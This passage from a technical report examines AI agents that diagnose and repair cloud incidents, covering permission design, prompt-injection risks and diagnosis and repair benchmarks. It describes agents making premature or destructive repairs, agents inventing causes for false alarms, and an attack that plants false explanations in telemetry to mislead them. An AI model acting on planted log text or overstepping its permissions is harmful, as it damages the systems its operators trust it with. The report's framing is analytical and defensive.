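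These restrictions fail if the diagnosing role can assume the repair role or edit its own policies, because the agent can then give itself write access. When an investigation needs more access, AWS suggests granting it for the specific operation and having a program revoke it afterwards.

### What AWS DevOps Agent can read

*AWS DevOps Agent*, an undated article on AWS's community site, re:Post, describes a working configuration. The customer creates an Agent Space, which defines the accounts, clusters and tools that the agent can see, and gives the space a dedicated role. The article suggests matching each space to an on-call team's responsibilities and using separate roles for production and test. A second role covers the web application where engineers read the findings, and a condition restricts that role to one Agent Space.

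The table's left and middle columns combine the article's list of minimum permissions with AmazonEKSViewPolicy, the view-only policy for Kubernetes. The right column follows because IAM and Kubernetes both reject any call that no policy allows.

| System | What the agent can read | Examples of what these permissions refuse |
|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch (metrics and alarms) | Metric values, alarm settings | Silencing or editing an alarm |
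| CloudWatch Logs | Log lines, the list of log groups | Deleting logs |
| EC2 (virtual machines) | The list of machines and their settings | Stopping or deleting a machine |
| RDS (databases) | Each database's size, version and status | Restarting or deleting a database, querying its tables |
| EKS (Amazon's Kubernetes service) | The list of clusters and their settings | Resizing or deleting a cluster |
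| AWS Config | Past settings of each resource | Changing a setting |
| CloudTrail (record of AWS calls) | Who called which operation, and when | Switching off the record |
| Inside a Kubernetes cluster | Running programs, their logs, deployments, configuration files | Restarts, scaling, rollbacks, opening a shell in a program, reading Kubernetes Secrets |

Read-only access is enough for a lot of diagnosis. In the article's example, a shop's catalogue page slowed from 1–2 seconds to 8–10. The agent used only read operations to check the programs in the catalogue's namespace, the metrics of each container (a packaged program with its own resource limits) and the deployment settings. It found that helper containers were using up resources and slowing down the main container they ran beside. Metrics for the group as a whole would have hidden the problem.

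For the checkout leak, the same permissions would let the agent see the climbing connection count, the refused connections in the logs and the change to the deployment at 02:40. To check the release for a schema change, the agent also needs access to the code repository, which the customer connects separately.

The configuration isn't strictly read-only, because the first role can also create one other role, which AWS's resource search service needs. The exception is minor, but it shows why an administrator should read the policies and not rely on the label. The article lists only the minimum permissions, and AWS's ready-made policy for the role, AIDevOpsAgentAccessPolicy, can allow more. The surest check is to take on the agent's role, try to delete a test program and confirm that the cluster blocks the attempt. The article also uses two different prefixes for the agent's permissions, "aidevops"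 and "devopsagent". A policy with the wrong prefix grants nothing, and the article mentions setups that complete normally but whose investigations then fail silently.

Large companies often place the Agent Space in a central account, where its role can assume a read-only role in every other account. The agent can then follow a fault from one account to another without anyone copying data between them. However, anyone who gains control of the central role can also read all of those accounts. AWS re:Post recommends reviewing these links quarterly and setting an alarm for unexpected increases in privilege.

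Least privilege conflicts with good diagnosis. The article states that more integrations make the agent's conclusions more accurate, and that a space with too narrow a scope misses necessary context. It advises starting narrow, triggering a test investigation, and adding accounts or tools if the agent lacks evidence. This works if someone also removes access the agent doesn't use. Broad access to metrics is safer than broad access to logs, because metrics are numbers, while log lines can contain any text.

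Write access should be granted separately from read access, as it was in Takayama's tests. The policies for AWS Ops Agent may differ from those in the table.

AWS also changed the identities that agents use at its December 2026 conference. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026), AWS IAM for Agents gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* adds that the identity is cryptographically verifiable and replaces practices such as using an employee's permissions. Separate identities for sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts for part of a task, could matter a good deal. If an investigator and a repairer share one identity, both have the repairer's permissions, and nobody can tell from the log which of them made a call.

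A verified identity doesn't restrict access, however. Someone still has to write a narrow policy for each identity and keep it narrow, and the number of policies is growing. ITPro cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in non-human identities.

### AOI: an agent in separate parts

An agent can also be divided into parts that only read and parts that make changes. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with four parts, each built on a language model. The Observer plans the investigation and keeps track of hypotheses, but can't run commands. The Probe runs read-only commands, such as those that list programs or fetch logs. The Executor makes changes, and a filter allows only commands that match a whitelist of 47 patterns. The Compressor shortens the output of the Probe and the Executor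 before the Observer reads it.

An investigation runs for up to 15 rounds. In each round, the Observer chooses whether to probe, execute or submit an answer. If it chooses to probe, the Probe can run up to five rounds of commands. If it chooses to execute, the Executor can check the system's state once more before acting, and it logs the action afterwards. The Compressor removes repeated lines, summarises the rest and passes on at most 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The Observer also keeps short summaries of earlier rounds to keep track of the investigation.

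Yang and colleagues tested AOI on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into three applications on live Kubernetes clusters. Of the 86 tasks they used, 32 involve determining whether there is a fault, 28 locating it, 13 finding its root cause and 13 repairing it. They mainly compared AOI with STRATUS, an earlier system that also uses several agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

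| Model and system | Fault present? | Location | Root cause | Repair | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with STRATUS, one run | 78.1 | 25.0 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini with AOI, one run | 90.6 | 32.1 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-14B with STRATUS, average of five runs | 41.3 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-14B with AOI, average of five runs | 66.9 | 27.9 | 7.7 | 23.1 | 38.6 |
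| Qwen3-14B with STRATUS, best of five runs | 75.0 | 32.1 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-14B with AOI, best of five runs | 100 | 53.6 | 30.8 | 46.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the benchmark's own agent, one run | 68.8 | 53.6 | 15.4 | 76.9 | 57.0 |

The paper's headline result, 66.3% against 41.9%, counts a task as solved if any of five runs succeeds. That measure is of little use for repairs in production, because every failed attempt makes another change to the live system. The averages, 38.6% and 22.1%, are a better guide to what a single attempt achieves.

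The fault-detection scores also need care because three of the 32 tasks are controls in which nothing is broken. A program that always reported a fault would get the other 29 right, or 90.6%, which is exactly what AOI scored with GPT-4o-mini. AOI may not have answered that way, but its score is no evidence that it can tell a healthy system from a broken one.

AOI with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, solved 3 of 13 repair tasks in every run, but not always the same three. Over five runs it solved six different tasks at least once, for a best-of-five score of 46.2%. An engineer who saw the agent fix a fault once therefore couldn't count on it to fix that fault again. This variation also weakens Yang and colleagues' interpretation of the stable score as a sign that the failures are fixed gaps in ability.

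The paper attributes the gains largely to separating reading from writing. It argues that the agent can explore freely without disturbing the system and changes something only once it has enough evidence, whereas STRATUS sometimes attempted repairs too early and corrupted the system's state. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. AOI also differs from STRATUS in its memory, output compression and planning. The component tests vary the Observer's training and the plans it receives, but always keep reading and writing separate. The main comparison also doesn't include a strong model such as Sonnet running inside AOI.

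To isolate the effect of separating the reading and writing roles, someone would have to compare two versions of the same agent, with the same model and memory, one with the roles separate and one with them merged. The test should count harmful and forbidden commands as well as solved tasks, because preventing harm is the main reason for separating them.

Yang and colleagues trained only the Observer, using 23 tasks, and tested it on 63 others, where its success rate rose from 33.7% to 42.9%. That is 27 tasks, one more than Sonnet solved. Its success on repairs stayed at one in seven because the Executor, which they had not trained, writes the repair commands.

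AOI shows that an agent can work under a strict division of roles and still do reasonably well by this benchmark's standards. A company that copies the design should give the Probe its own read-only credential as well as a list of permitted commands. A text filter can miss a write command that its author didn't foresee, but the cluster would still reject it because the credential is read-only.

### What read-only access doesn't prevent

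Even read-only access can do harm, most obviously by exposing secrets and customer data. The Kubernetes view policy blocks Secrets, the objects meant for passwords and keys, but developers also put passwords in ordinary configuration files and deployment settings, which the agent can still read. Logs are a worse risk, since a program that records each failed payment in full may include names, addresses and parts of card numbers. The agent sends whatever it reads to a language model, often run by another company, and may repeat it in a ticket or chat channel.

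The simplest remedy is to keep such data out of telemetry and to mask what remains before the agent reads it. AWS is previewing a feature that gives agents isolated versions of a production database with sensitive data masked, according to MarketBeat. The feature is meant for testing changes, but the same approach would suit a diagnosis that depends on what the tables contain.

An agent with read-only access can also leak data through its queries. AWS DevOps Agent accepts customers' own tool servers if they offer only read-only tools, and these servers must be reachable from the public internet. A read-only search doesn't change anything on an outside server, but the server receives whatever the agent puts in the query, which could include a customer's details or an internal password. A company therefore also has to limit where the agent can send text.

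Read-only access can also be expensive. Suppose the shop keeps 30 terabytes of logs for a month, and its log service charges half a cent for each gigabyte it scans. Searching the last hour costs about 21 cents, while searching the whole month costs $150. An agent that gets stuck and repeats the monthly search 40 times spends $6,000, more than the $5,000 that a quick repair would save. A limit on the time range and a budget for each investigation would prevent this.

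Queries also use capacity that customers need. At 03:07 the shop's database has no free connections, so the agent can't query it. If ten parallel investigations each held five connections before then, they would take up 50 of the 300 spare ones, and the database would run out about four and a half minutes earlier. The agent could more safely get the connection count from the monitoring system, which already has it, or use one connection reserved for diagnosis.

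Some operations that look like reads change something. Receiving a message from a queue can hide it from the program that should process it. Asking a program for a copy of its memory can freeze the program while it writes the copy. In-house tools are a particular risk, since a developer may have built a web address that clears a cache when opened. Permissions that rely on names like "get" and "describe" don't catch these cases, so whoever sets up the agent has to check what each of its tools does.

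A read-only agent may also find a credential that allows writing. If a deployment script contains an administrator's key and the agent can both read the script and send requests to the cloud, it can act as that administrator. This works even though the agent's own role is read-only, because the cloud authorizes each request based on the key used. Excess permissions played a part in the accidents involving AWS's Kiro and the software company PocketOS. Before switching the agent on, a company should look for such keys everywhere the agent can read, and allow it to send requests only through tools that use the agent's own credential.

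AWS has begun to offer a way to keep keys out of those places. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* (2026) reports that AWS IAM Credential Broker, in public preview since 29 November, stores the credentials for outside services itself. For services that use OAuth, a standard for delegated access, it gives the program only short-lived tokens. It can also supply API keys, which don't necessarily expire. After a user has approved access once, the broker renews tokens in the background so that an agent can finish a long task without asking again. The agent therefore keeps its access until someone withdraws the approval, even though each token is short-lived.

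### The confused deputy

An agent with no write permission can still cause changes through a person or program that has it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy described it in 1988 with the case of a compiler that had permission to write to the directory where billing records were stored. A user with no access to those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it.

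In cloud operations, the deputy is whoever acts on the diagnosing agent's findings. Suppose the agent wrongly reports that the shop's database has hung and needs a restart. It can't restart anything, but a repair agent with the right permission can, and so can an engineer who clicks "Approve". If neither checks the finding, the diagnosing agent in effect has the repairer's permissions. In AOI, the Executor's whitelist limits which commands a mistake by the Observer can trigger, but a whitelisted command can still be the wrong one.

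The service that makes changes therefore shouldn't act on a command or a paragraph of reasoning alone. The diagnosing agent can instead submit a problem class, a target and references to its evidence, and the service can retrieve that evidence again under its own identity. The shop's gateway would check the database's status and find it running but out of connections, which doesn't match the pattern that would justify a restart.

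Another defence is to pass along the identity of whoever started the request. AWS describes an access token that names both the agent and the user it acts for, so that the receiving service can check both. An employee who isn't allowed to restart the database then can't get the agent to do it. This works well when a person starts the conversation, but when an alarm starts it at 03:07, no user's permissions can limit the request, and the idea for the repair may have come from a line in a log.

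### Logs that contain outsiders' text

Outsiders write part of that log. The shop's programs may record what a customer types into a product search or delivery note, and even a failed request can leave text its sender chose. A person reading the log usually recognises such text as input, but a language model receives the log and its own instructions as one stream of text and may treat the outsider's words as something to act on, a problem called prompt injection.

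The planted text can look like evidence rather than an order, for instance an error message that blames the wrong component and mentions a fix. Filters that search for instructions will often miss it because it contains none. It also gives the diagnosing agent what it is looking for, an explanation of the problem.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini et al., 2025) examines this risk in AIOps, the use of AI in IT operations. Its automated attack needs no prior knowledge of the target system. The attack sends requests that cause errors, which puts the attacker's text into the telemetry and gives the agent a plausible but false explanation of what went wrong. In the tests, agents that trusted this explanation took actions that damaged the systems they were supposed to protect. The attacker had no login or write permission, so this is the confused deputy problem again, except that an outsider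 rather than a user misdirects the agent.

The paper's proposed defence, AIOpsShield, sanitises text from users in the telemetry before the agent reads it. It relies on telemetry having a regular structure in which such text plays only a small part. In the paper's experiments, AIOpsShield reliably blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

The approach makes sense for the shop, because an agent can diagnose the connection leak without reading any delivery notes. But occasionally the user's text causes the fault, as when an unusual character in an address crashes the program that prints labels. An agent that sees only a placeholder can't find that fault and should pass the incident to an engineer. Sanitising also doesn't help if the attacker controls one of the shop's own programs, which can report false numbers in the normal format.

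Splitting an agent into parts gives only limited protection. In AOI's design, the Compressor reads the raw output and summarises it for the Observer. If the Compressor accepts a planted explanation, the Observer receives it as a finding, without the clues that might have shown its source. Summaries should therefore give the source of each statement and mark which fields outsiders can write to.

The strongest protection is to make permission to act depend on evidence that outsiders can't write. The signature for the shop's leak can meet this standard. The release system supplies the release time, and the database supplies the connection count. For the log lines about refused connections, the checking program can match only the database's own error code. A planted message that blames the release satisfies none of these conditions.

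Even so, an outsider can influence some numbers without writing any text. An attacker who floods the shop with requests just after a real release can drive up the connection count and might trigger a rollback. If the release contained a security patch, the rollback would restore the weakness the attacker wants to use. The shop can prevent this by marking security fixes in the release record and requiring a person to approve their removal.

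## How often agents find the right cause

A read-only agent produces a report, so its value depends on how often the diagnosis is right. On one large set of recorded incidents, the best language models named the cause in 78% of cases for one application and 68% for another. On a smaller set with stricter scoring, the best result was 56%. Strong models can fail completely on faults that only slow a system down, and weaker models are sometimes right in fewer than a third of cases. In its announcement, AWS cites a figure of 94% from its customers but doesn't explain how it was measured.

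### What counts as the right cause

Researchers usually test diagnosis on recorded evidence. They break a test system on purpose, save what its monitoring and diagnostic commands return, and let agents investigate the recording. They know the cause because they chose the fault. Every agent also sees the same incident, whereas on a live system the same fault can last longer or spread further in one run than in the next. But agents can't request data the researchers didn't save.

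At the shop, an agent could be "right" in three ways. It could name the component, which is the checkout service. It could name the mechanism, which is that the version released at 02:40 leaves database connections open. Or it could give the full chain of evidence: the connection count was flat before 02:40 and has climbed since, the database now refuses connections, and the new code fails to close connections after certain requests.

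An agent's choice of repair depends on how much it knows about the cause. If it knows only which component is at fault, it may choose a restart, which helps only briefly. If it also knows the mechanism of the failure, it can choose a rollback instead. When the agent reports its evidence as well, an engineer or a gateway can check the choice before anything changes.

Google is stricter about the mitigation its agent proposes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues count it as correct only if it exactly matches the expert's answer, including the program and version, so "roll back" alone gets no credit.

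### Right answers with missing evidence

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 754 recorded incidents covering 57 types of fault. They injected each fault into one of two demonstration applications, Online Boutique (11 services) or Train Ticket (41 services), confirmed that it had the intended effect, then ran twelve diagnostic tools against the broken system and saved the responses. The agent starts with a description of the symptom and has 20 steps. At each step it picks a tool and a target, such as the logs of one service, and gets the saved response. Its answer counts as correct if it names the right component and fault type.

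GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, did best on Online Boutique with 78%, and GPT-5 did best on Train Ticket with 68%. On Online Boutique, every model found the component more often than the fault type. GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases and the right fault type in 69%. On Train Ticket, Qwen3.5-Plus named the right fault type but the wrong component or none in about 15% of cases. This can happen when a shared database fails and the errors appear in the logs of the services that use it.

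These averages combine very different kinds of incidents. On Train Ticket, GPT-5 solved 88% of the cases rated easy, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard cases there were overloaded processors, network delays and lost packets, faults during which every program can look healthy. The best model solved 29% of them.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the agent had seen the evidence for its answer. For each case, annotators listed the facts that establish the cause and alternative ways to find them. In one example, a Kubernetes Service, the object that directs traffic to replicas, looks for a label that none of the replicas has. A complete investigation establishes that the Service has no replicas to send traffic to, which label it looks for, and which label the replicas have. One agent found the first two facts and correctly reported a mismatch, but its evidence was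 incomplete because it never looked at the replicas' labels.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from Wang and colleagues' results.

| Model and application | Right cause | Complete evidence | Right when evidence was complete | Right when it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Online Boutique | 68% | 39% | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, Train Ticket | 68% | 40% | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Online Boutique | 72% | 64% | 88% | 44% |
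| Qwen3-14B, Online Boutique | 42% | 55% | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, Train Ticket | 25% | 39% | 54% | 6% |

GPT-5's diagnoses are almost always right when it has collected complete evidence, and right about half the time when it hasn't. Complete evidence is a much weaker sign of a correct diagnosis for Qwen3-14B, a small model that often collects the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion. A company can't use these rates directly, because the annotators knew the true cause when they listed the facts that count as complete evidence. In production, a program can only check the evidence for the cause that the agent claims.

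The measure also depends heavily on what the annotators accept as evidence. An earlier version of the paper reported that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best model on Online Boutique, was right in 76% of cases but had complete evidence in only 38%, and other researchers still cite those figures. In the current version's comparable test, the model is still right in 76% of cases but has complete evidence in 64%, so the gap is real but smaller than first reported. Accuracy didn't change, so the scoring of the evidence probably did. Wang and colleagues read 100 investigations with right answers but incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at a telling log line or event without tracing its source. In 22, it had guessed from ambiguous evidence, and in the other 5 it had found a valid route that the annotators had missed.

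The program around the model also affects the results. GLM-5.1 in a simple loop of tool calls found the right cause in 55% of Train Ticket cases and complete evidence in 38%. Inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the same model found the right cause in 67% and complete evidence in 81%, using about 60% more text. Evidence gathering improved far more than accuracy, which suggests that many of the remaining errors came from misreading the evidence.

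Giving models three successful past investigations with similar symptoms raised average accuracy across three models from 70% to 79% on Online Boutique but lowered it from 58% to 56% on Train Ticket. Similar symptoms can have different causes, and nobody can tell which past incident is relevant until they know the cause.

### Naming every cause and nothing else

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) scores agents more strictly. It consists of 59 recorded Kubernetes incidents, 19 of them private. The agent has to list every object responsible for the incident, such as a deployment or a network rule. It scores zero if it misses any, and otherwise its score is the share of its list that is correct. At the shop, where only the checkout deployment is responsible, listing it alone would score 100%, adding the database would reduce the score to 50%, and listing only the database would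 score zero.

Each model attempts every task three times. At the launch in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. By late November, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol was first with 56.2%, ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The gap between first and second place is about a third of one task, so the order of the top two means little.

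An agent that always found the cause but usually also listed one object that wasn't at fault would score about 56%, so that score doesn't mean the model misses the cause 44% of the time. Artificial Analysis and IBM report that agents sometimes name the tool that injected the fault. The test counts this as an error, but an ordinary outage involves no such tool.

Models that investigated for longer weren't more accurate. At launch, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored only 30%. Short investigations didn't guarantee success either. GPT-6 Astra used the fewest turns in November, about 13, but isn't among the top three. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't contradict the Codex result, where the same model did better with more steps.

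### What a pooled score hides

OpenRCA (Xu and colleagues, 2025) is an older benchmark of 335 cases from four systems. Each question requires identifying the faulty component, the reason for the failure, the time it happened, or some combination of these, and partly correct answers earn partial credit. The benchmark's leaderboard ranks language-model agents, but Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, used it to test conventional programs that rank metrics by how suspicious they look. No program scored above 24% on any of the four systems, or above 16% when only fully correct answers counted. On one system, three published methods scored 4% to 6% with partial credit and zero without it, so their ranking relative to each other depended entirely on partly correct answers.

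OpenRCA was one of three groups of benchmarks in a wider audit by Hu and colleagues, who tested whether a method with a better average is also better on each system. They ran 16 methods, none of them a language-model agent, on 778 cases from 11 systems. For each pair of methods, they calculated the average lead and the standard deviation of that lead across the systems. Between published methods, 14 of the 15 leads larger than their standard deviation held on every system, while 6 of the 8 smaller ones reversed on at least one.

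A method called BARO beat another, CIRCA, by 6, 14 and 23 points on three applications. Its average lead was 15 points, with a spread of 8. Another method, CausalRCA, was 8 points ahead of RCD on one application, 21 behind on the next and 5 ahead on the last. On average CausalRCA was 3 points behind, with a spread of 16, even though it is the better choice for two of the three applications.

This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a lead whose average is larger than its spread can rarely change sign. It also doesn't predict much about a new system. Hu and colleagues left out one system at a time and used the others to choose between neighbouring methods. Of the 36 choices, 8 were wrong, and leads above their spread were wrong about as often as those below it.

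The ranking of language-model agents also depends on the system they are tested on. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 scored 10 points below GLM-5.1 on Online Boutique and 15 points above it on Train Ticket. GPT-5's average was less than 3 points higher, which is almost no help to a company choosing a model for its own system.

A change in the telemetry can greatly reduce a method's accuracy, even on the same application. BARO ranked the right service first in 85% of cases on a demonstration shop called Sock Shop, but in only 7% of cases in a second set of recordings from the same application. The second set included disk activity, and BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 81 of 90 cases, whatever the fault was. A program that acted on the first suggestion would have been wrong nearly every time. The true cause was still among the first three suggestions in 96% of cases, so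 an engineer who read the whole list would still have found it useful.

Hu and colleagues also found that some methods failed without an error message and returned the input columns in their original order, which the scoring program scored as a diagnosis. A company comparing products should therefore test them on its own past incidents and repeat the test when its monitoring changes.

### Four errors at the shop

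Wang and colleagues read a selection of failed investigations to see what went wrong. They chose the cases for variety, so they can describe the errors but can't say how common each one is.

**Mistaking a symptom for the cause.** Agents often blamed the component with the most visible trouble. At 03:07 that is the shop's database, which is refusing connections. An agent that blames it might recommend raising the connection limit from 500 to 1,000. If the server could handle that many, checkout would recover, then fail again about 45 minutes later when the leak had used up the extra 500. Some agents also caused a symptom themselves by testing a connection on the wrong port, then took the refusal as evidence of an outage.

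**Blaming the latest change without evidence.** Suppose the shop also released a new recommendations page at 03:00. An agent that blames the most recent release would roll back that page and leave the leak in place. Timing is good evidence only when releases are rare. A given half-hour has about a 2% chance of containing a release if there is one a day, but at six an hour, almost every alarm comes soon after one. The agent needs a comparison that could prove it wrong, such as the connection count before and after 02:40. While a release is still rolling out, the agent could also compare old replicas with new ones. In Google's investigation dashboards, finding a change that coincides with an alarm and establishing that it caused the problem are separate capabilities, and the second ranks higher. Wang and colleagues saw a more general form of this error in agents that settled on the first plausible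 explanation and never checked another.

**An agent can miss a second fault.** Suppose the key that checkout uses with its payment provider expires at 03:10, while the agent is still investigating the leak. The rollback stops the leak, but customers still can't pay, so the agent may conclude that the rollback was a mistake and restore the faulty version. Cloud-OpsBench can't measure how often agents miss a second fault, because each of its cases has a single verified fault. ITBench-AA gives a score of zero if the agent misses any cause.

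**Agents can invent a cause when nothing is broken.** Suppose a monitoring error counts every failed checkout request ten times, so that a normal failure rate of 0.2% appears as 2% and sets off the alarm. The right diagnosis is that checkout is healthy. But an agent told to find the cause will usually find something unusual among dozens of services, perhaps a slow query or a recent configuration change.

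The main test of this error is ORCA-bench, by Gong and colleagues, which also varies how many faults occur together. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a paper that mainly tests repairs, reports that ORCA-bench has 884 incidents and 195 no-fault controls, in which the right answer is to change nothing. Among the benchmarks based on recorded evidence that the paper compares, including Cloud-OpsBench, ITBench-AA and OpenRCA, only ORCA-bench has such controls. The weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. *Incident-Arena* doesn't give separate figures for incidents and controls, and stronger models presumably do better.

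False alarms can make an agent much less reliable than its benchmark score suggests. Suppose 30 of the shop's next 100 alarms are false, and the agent finds the cause of 80% of real faults but names a cause for every alarm. Only 56 of its 100 reports will be right, though it would still score 80% on a benchmark where every case has a real fault.

### What AWS and Google report from the field

AWS's announcement is the source of the 94% figure. In it, AWS writes that customers and partners who used the preview of its DevOps Agent report "up to 75% lower MTTR, 80% faster investigations ...", where MTTR is the mean time to resolution. AWS doesn't give the number of incidents there, define a correct root cause or say who judged the answers. If "up to" applies to all three figures, 94% may be the best result that any customer reported. The figure may also exclude incidents in which the agent reached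 no conclusion. For example, if the agent gave an answer in 60% of incidents and was right in 94% of those, it would have found the cause in 56% of all incidents. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* repeats the number without explaining how it was measured.

The 94% figure could still be accurate for some customers, such as a company whose incidents are mostly failed image downloads and exhausted quotas, which models already diagnose well. But it doesn't show how the agent would do on another company's incidents. In the same announcement, AWS gives new customers better advice, which is to have the agent investigate an incident from the past 30 days that engineers have already solved, and compare the results. The test is fair only if the agent can't read the ticket or chat where the engineers recorded the answer.

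Google measured how long its engineers took to mitigate incidents. In an A/B test, mitigation took 10% less time when engineers got an AI-generated hypothesis than when they didn't. This is stronger evidence than customers' estimates of how long an investigation would otherwise have taken. If the comparison covers every incident in which engineers got a hypothesis, the 10% already accounts for the time they lost on wrong ones.

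The reduction of roughly 44% from the investigation dashboards is harder to interpret. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe an A/B test for it, and it applies only to supported incidents. These may be the ones product teams already understood best, because the dashboards run more than a hundred diagnostic programs that those teams wrote for their own services. Automatic anomaly detection increased the number of findings by 195%, but that doesn't show how many of the extra findings were relevant.

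### When a doubtful diagnosis is still useful

A diagnosis that is too unreliable for automatic repair can still help an engineer, because checking a wrong lead wastes only time. Suppose the shop's engineer needs 40 minutes to find a cause alone and 5 minutes to check the agent's suggestion. The search then takes 5 minutes if the suggestion is right and 45 if it is wrong. If the agent's accuracy is q, the average search takes 5 + 40(1 − q) minutes, which is less than 40 whenever q is above 12.5%. At 56%, the engineer finds the cause in about 23 minutes on average.

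An agent that acts alone has to be right far more often when mistakes are costly. If a correct repair saves the shop $5,000 and a wrong one costs it $50,000, an agent that finds the right cause 56% of the time would lose the shop an average of $19,200 per incident, even if every correct diagnosis led to a correct repair. If a wrong repair costs only $2,000, the same agent would save the shop an average of about $1,900 per incident.

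An agent's suggestion saves an engineer more time when it is easy to check. If the agent names a cause without evidence and checking it takes 20 minutes, the agent has to be right in more than 50% of cases to save any time. At 56%, it saves only about two minutes on average. This is one reason to prefer an agent that collects complete evidence over one that is right slightly more often.

The engineer also has to reject the wrong suggestions. Someone who has just woken up may accept a plausible but wrong explanation, especially if the previous ten were right. If the agent is wrong in 44% of incidents and the engineer misses one wrong suggestion in four, the engineer approves a repair for the wrong cause in 11% of incidents. An A/B test of the average time to mitigate could miss this harm, because small time savings in many incidents can offset a few damaging repairs.

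## How often a correct diagnosis leads to a safe repair

Agents are much worse at choosing a repair than at finding the cause of an incident. On one set of Kubernetes incidents, five language models found the cause in at least 89% of cases, but when they had found it, they chose a valid repair only 38% to 61% of the time. On a stricter database benchmark, automated systems safely repaired 12% of the scenarios, while human administrators repaired 93%.

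### Four repairs for one leak

Suppose the agent correctly concludes that the version released at 02:40 leaks database connections. It could restart the replicas, add more, raise the database's connection limit or roll back the release. The table uses an assumed time of three minutes for each action.

| Repair | Checkout at 03:10 | Fails again | What else it can affect | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
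| Restart all 40 replicas | Works | About 03:37 | Payments in progress | Nothing |
| Add 20 replicas | Still down | Never recovers | Cost | 20 replicas that someone must remove |
| Raise the limit from 500 to 1,000 | Works | About 03:55 | Every service that uses the database | The limit |
| Roll back the release | Works | Not from this bug | Payments in progress, and recent orders if their format changed | The version, until a developer fixes the bug |

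The connection limit is a single number, but changing it has the widest blast radius of the four. Each open connection uses memory, so 1,000 of them could exhaust the database server and stop services that have nothing to do with checkout. The type of database also matters. MySQL applies a new limit immediately, while PostgreSQL needs a restart, which disconnects every service. (That restart would also close the leaked connections, so checkout would last until about 04:22.)

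The best repair depends on facts that aren't part of the diagnosis. Rolling back the release is clearly better than restarting the replicas, unless the release changed the format of orders. If it did, the agent should restart the replicas and wake a developer, even though the cause is the same.

### Valid and invalid repairs after a correct diagnosis

In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models go from identifying the cause to choosing a suitable action. They injected eight types of fault into six services of the demonstration shop Online Boutique and kept the 302 incidents with complete recordings. For each incident, the model reads the recording, names the faulty service and fault type, and picks one of seven operations. It must also name the operation's target and supply any details needed, such as a new memory limit.

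A plan is valid if it matches a repair the researchers listed for that incident. Suppose a DNS fault breaks the system that turns a service's name into a network address. Restarting the service is an invalid repair, because the restarted program relies on the same broken lookup. The valid repair is to fix the lookup.

The table shows the models' results when they could retrieve reference text before answering. The last column is calculated from the paper's results for each type of fault.

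| Model family | Right service and fault type | Valid repair when both were right | Valid repair, all incidents | Valid repair, leaving out DNS faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 99.7% | 60.5% | 60.3% | 88% |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 56.5% | 53.0% | 78% |
| Kimi | 99.0% | 52.2% | 51.7% | 76% |
| Qwen | 94.7% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 71% |
| MiniMax | 92.4% | 38.0% | 36.8% | 54% |

These models therefore chose an invalid repair for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. Without retrieval, the range was 59.1% to 75.3%. With no examples, GLM diagnosed 99.0% of incidents correctly, but only 31.8% of its repairs for those incidents were valid. Retrieval nearly doubled the share of valid repairs while barely changing diagnostic accuracy, which suggests that the model mostly lacked knowledge about repairs, of the kind a company's runbooks contain.

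More telemetry did not consistently increase the share of valid repairs. When events, metrics and runtime state were added to the logs, Qwen's share rose from 32.1% to 48.0%, but GLM's stayed at 61.9% and Kimi's fell from 54.6% to 51.0%.

DNS faults lower these averages considerably. They make up 96 of the 302 incidents, and none of the five models produced a valid repair for any of them. Every model was right at least 92% of the time on failed programs and network delays, and every time on overloaded processors, because the correct response to these faults is a restart or extra replicas. On memory shortages, the models were right 29% to 65% of the time. Another company's average would depend on what share of its incidents have a routine repair.

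Of the 755 invalid plans from the five models, 68% used the wrong operation, and another 30% had a plausible operation but were incomplete. Qwen's DNS repairs, for example, often failed because they left out the dependency to fix. An action gateway would reject a request with a missing field, so the shop would stay down but the request would do no new damage. Even if every incomplete plan concerned DNS, about half of the DNS plans would still have used the wrong operation.

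Qi and colleagues also tested a fixed rule that assigns one action to each type of fault. When given the true cause, the rule produced a valid repair in 59.9% of incidents, about the same as GLM after a correct diagnosis. A company with a reliable diagnosis and only these eight faults would gain almost nothing by having the best of these models, rather than a lookup table, choose the action.

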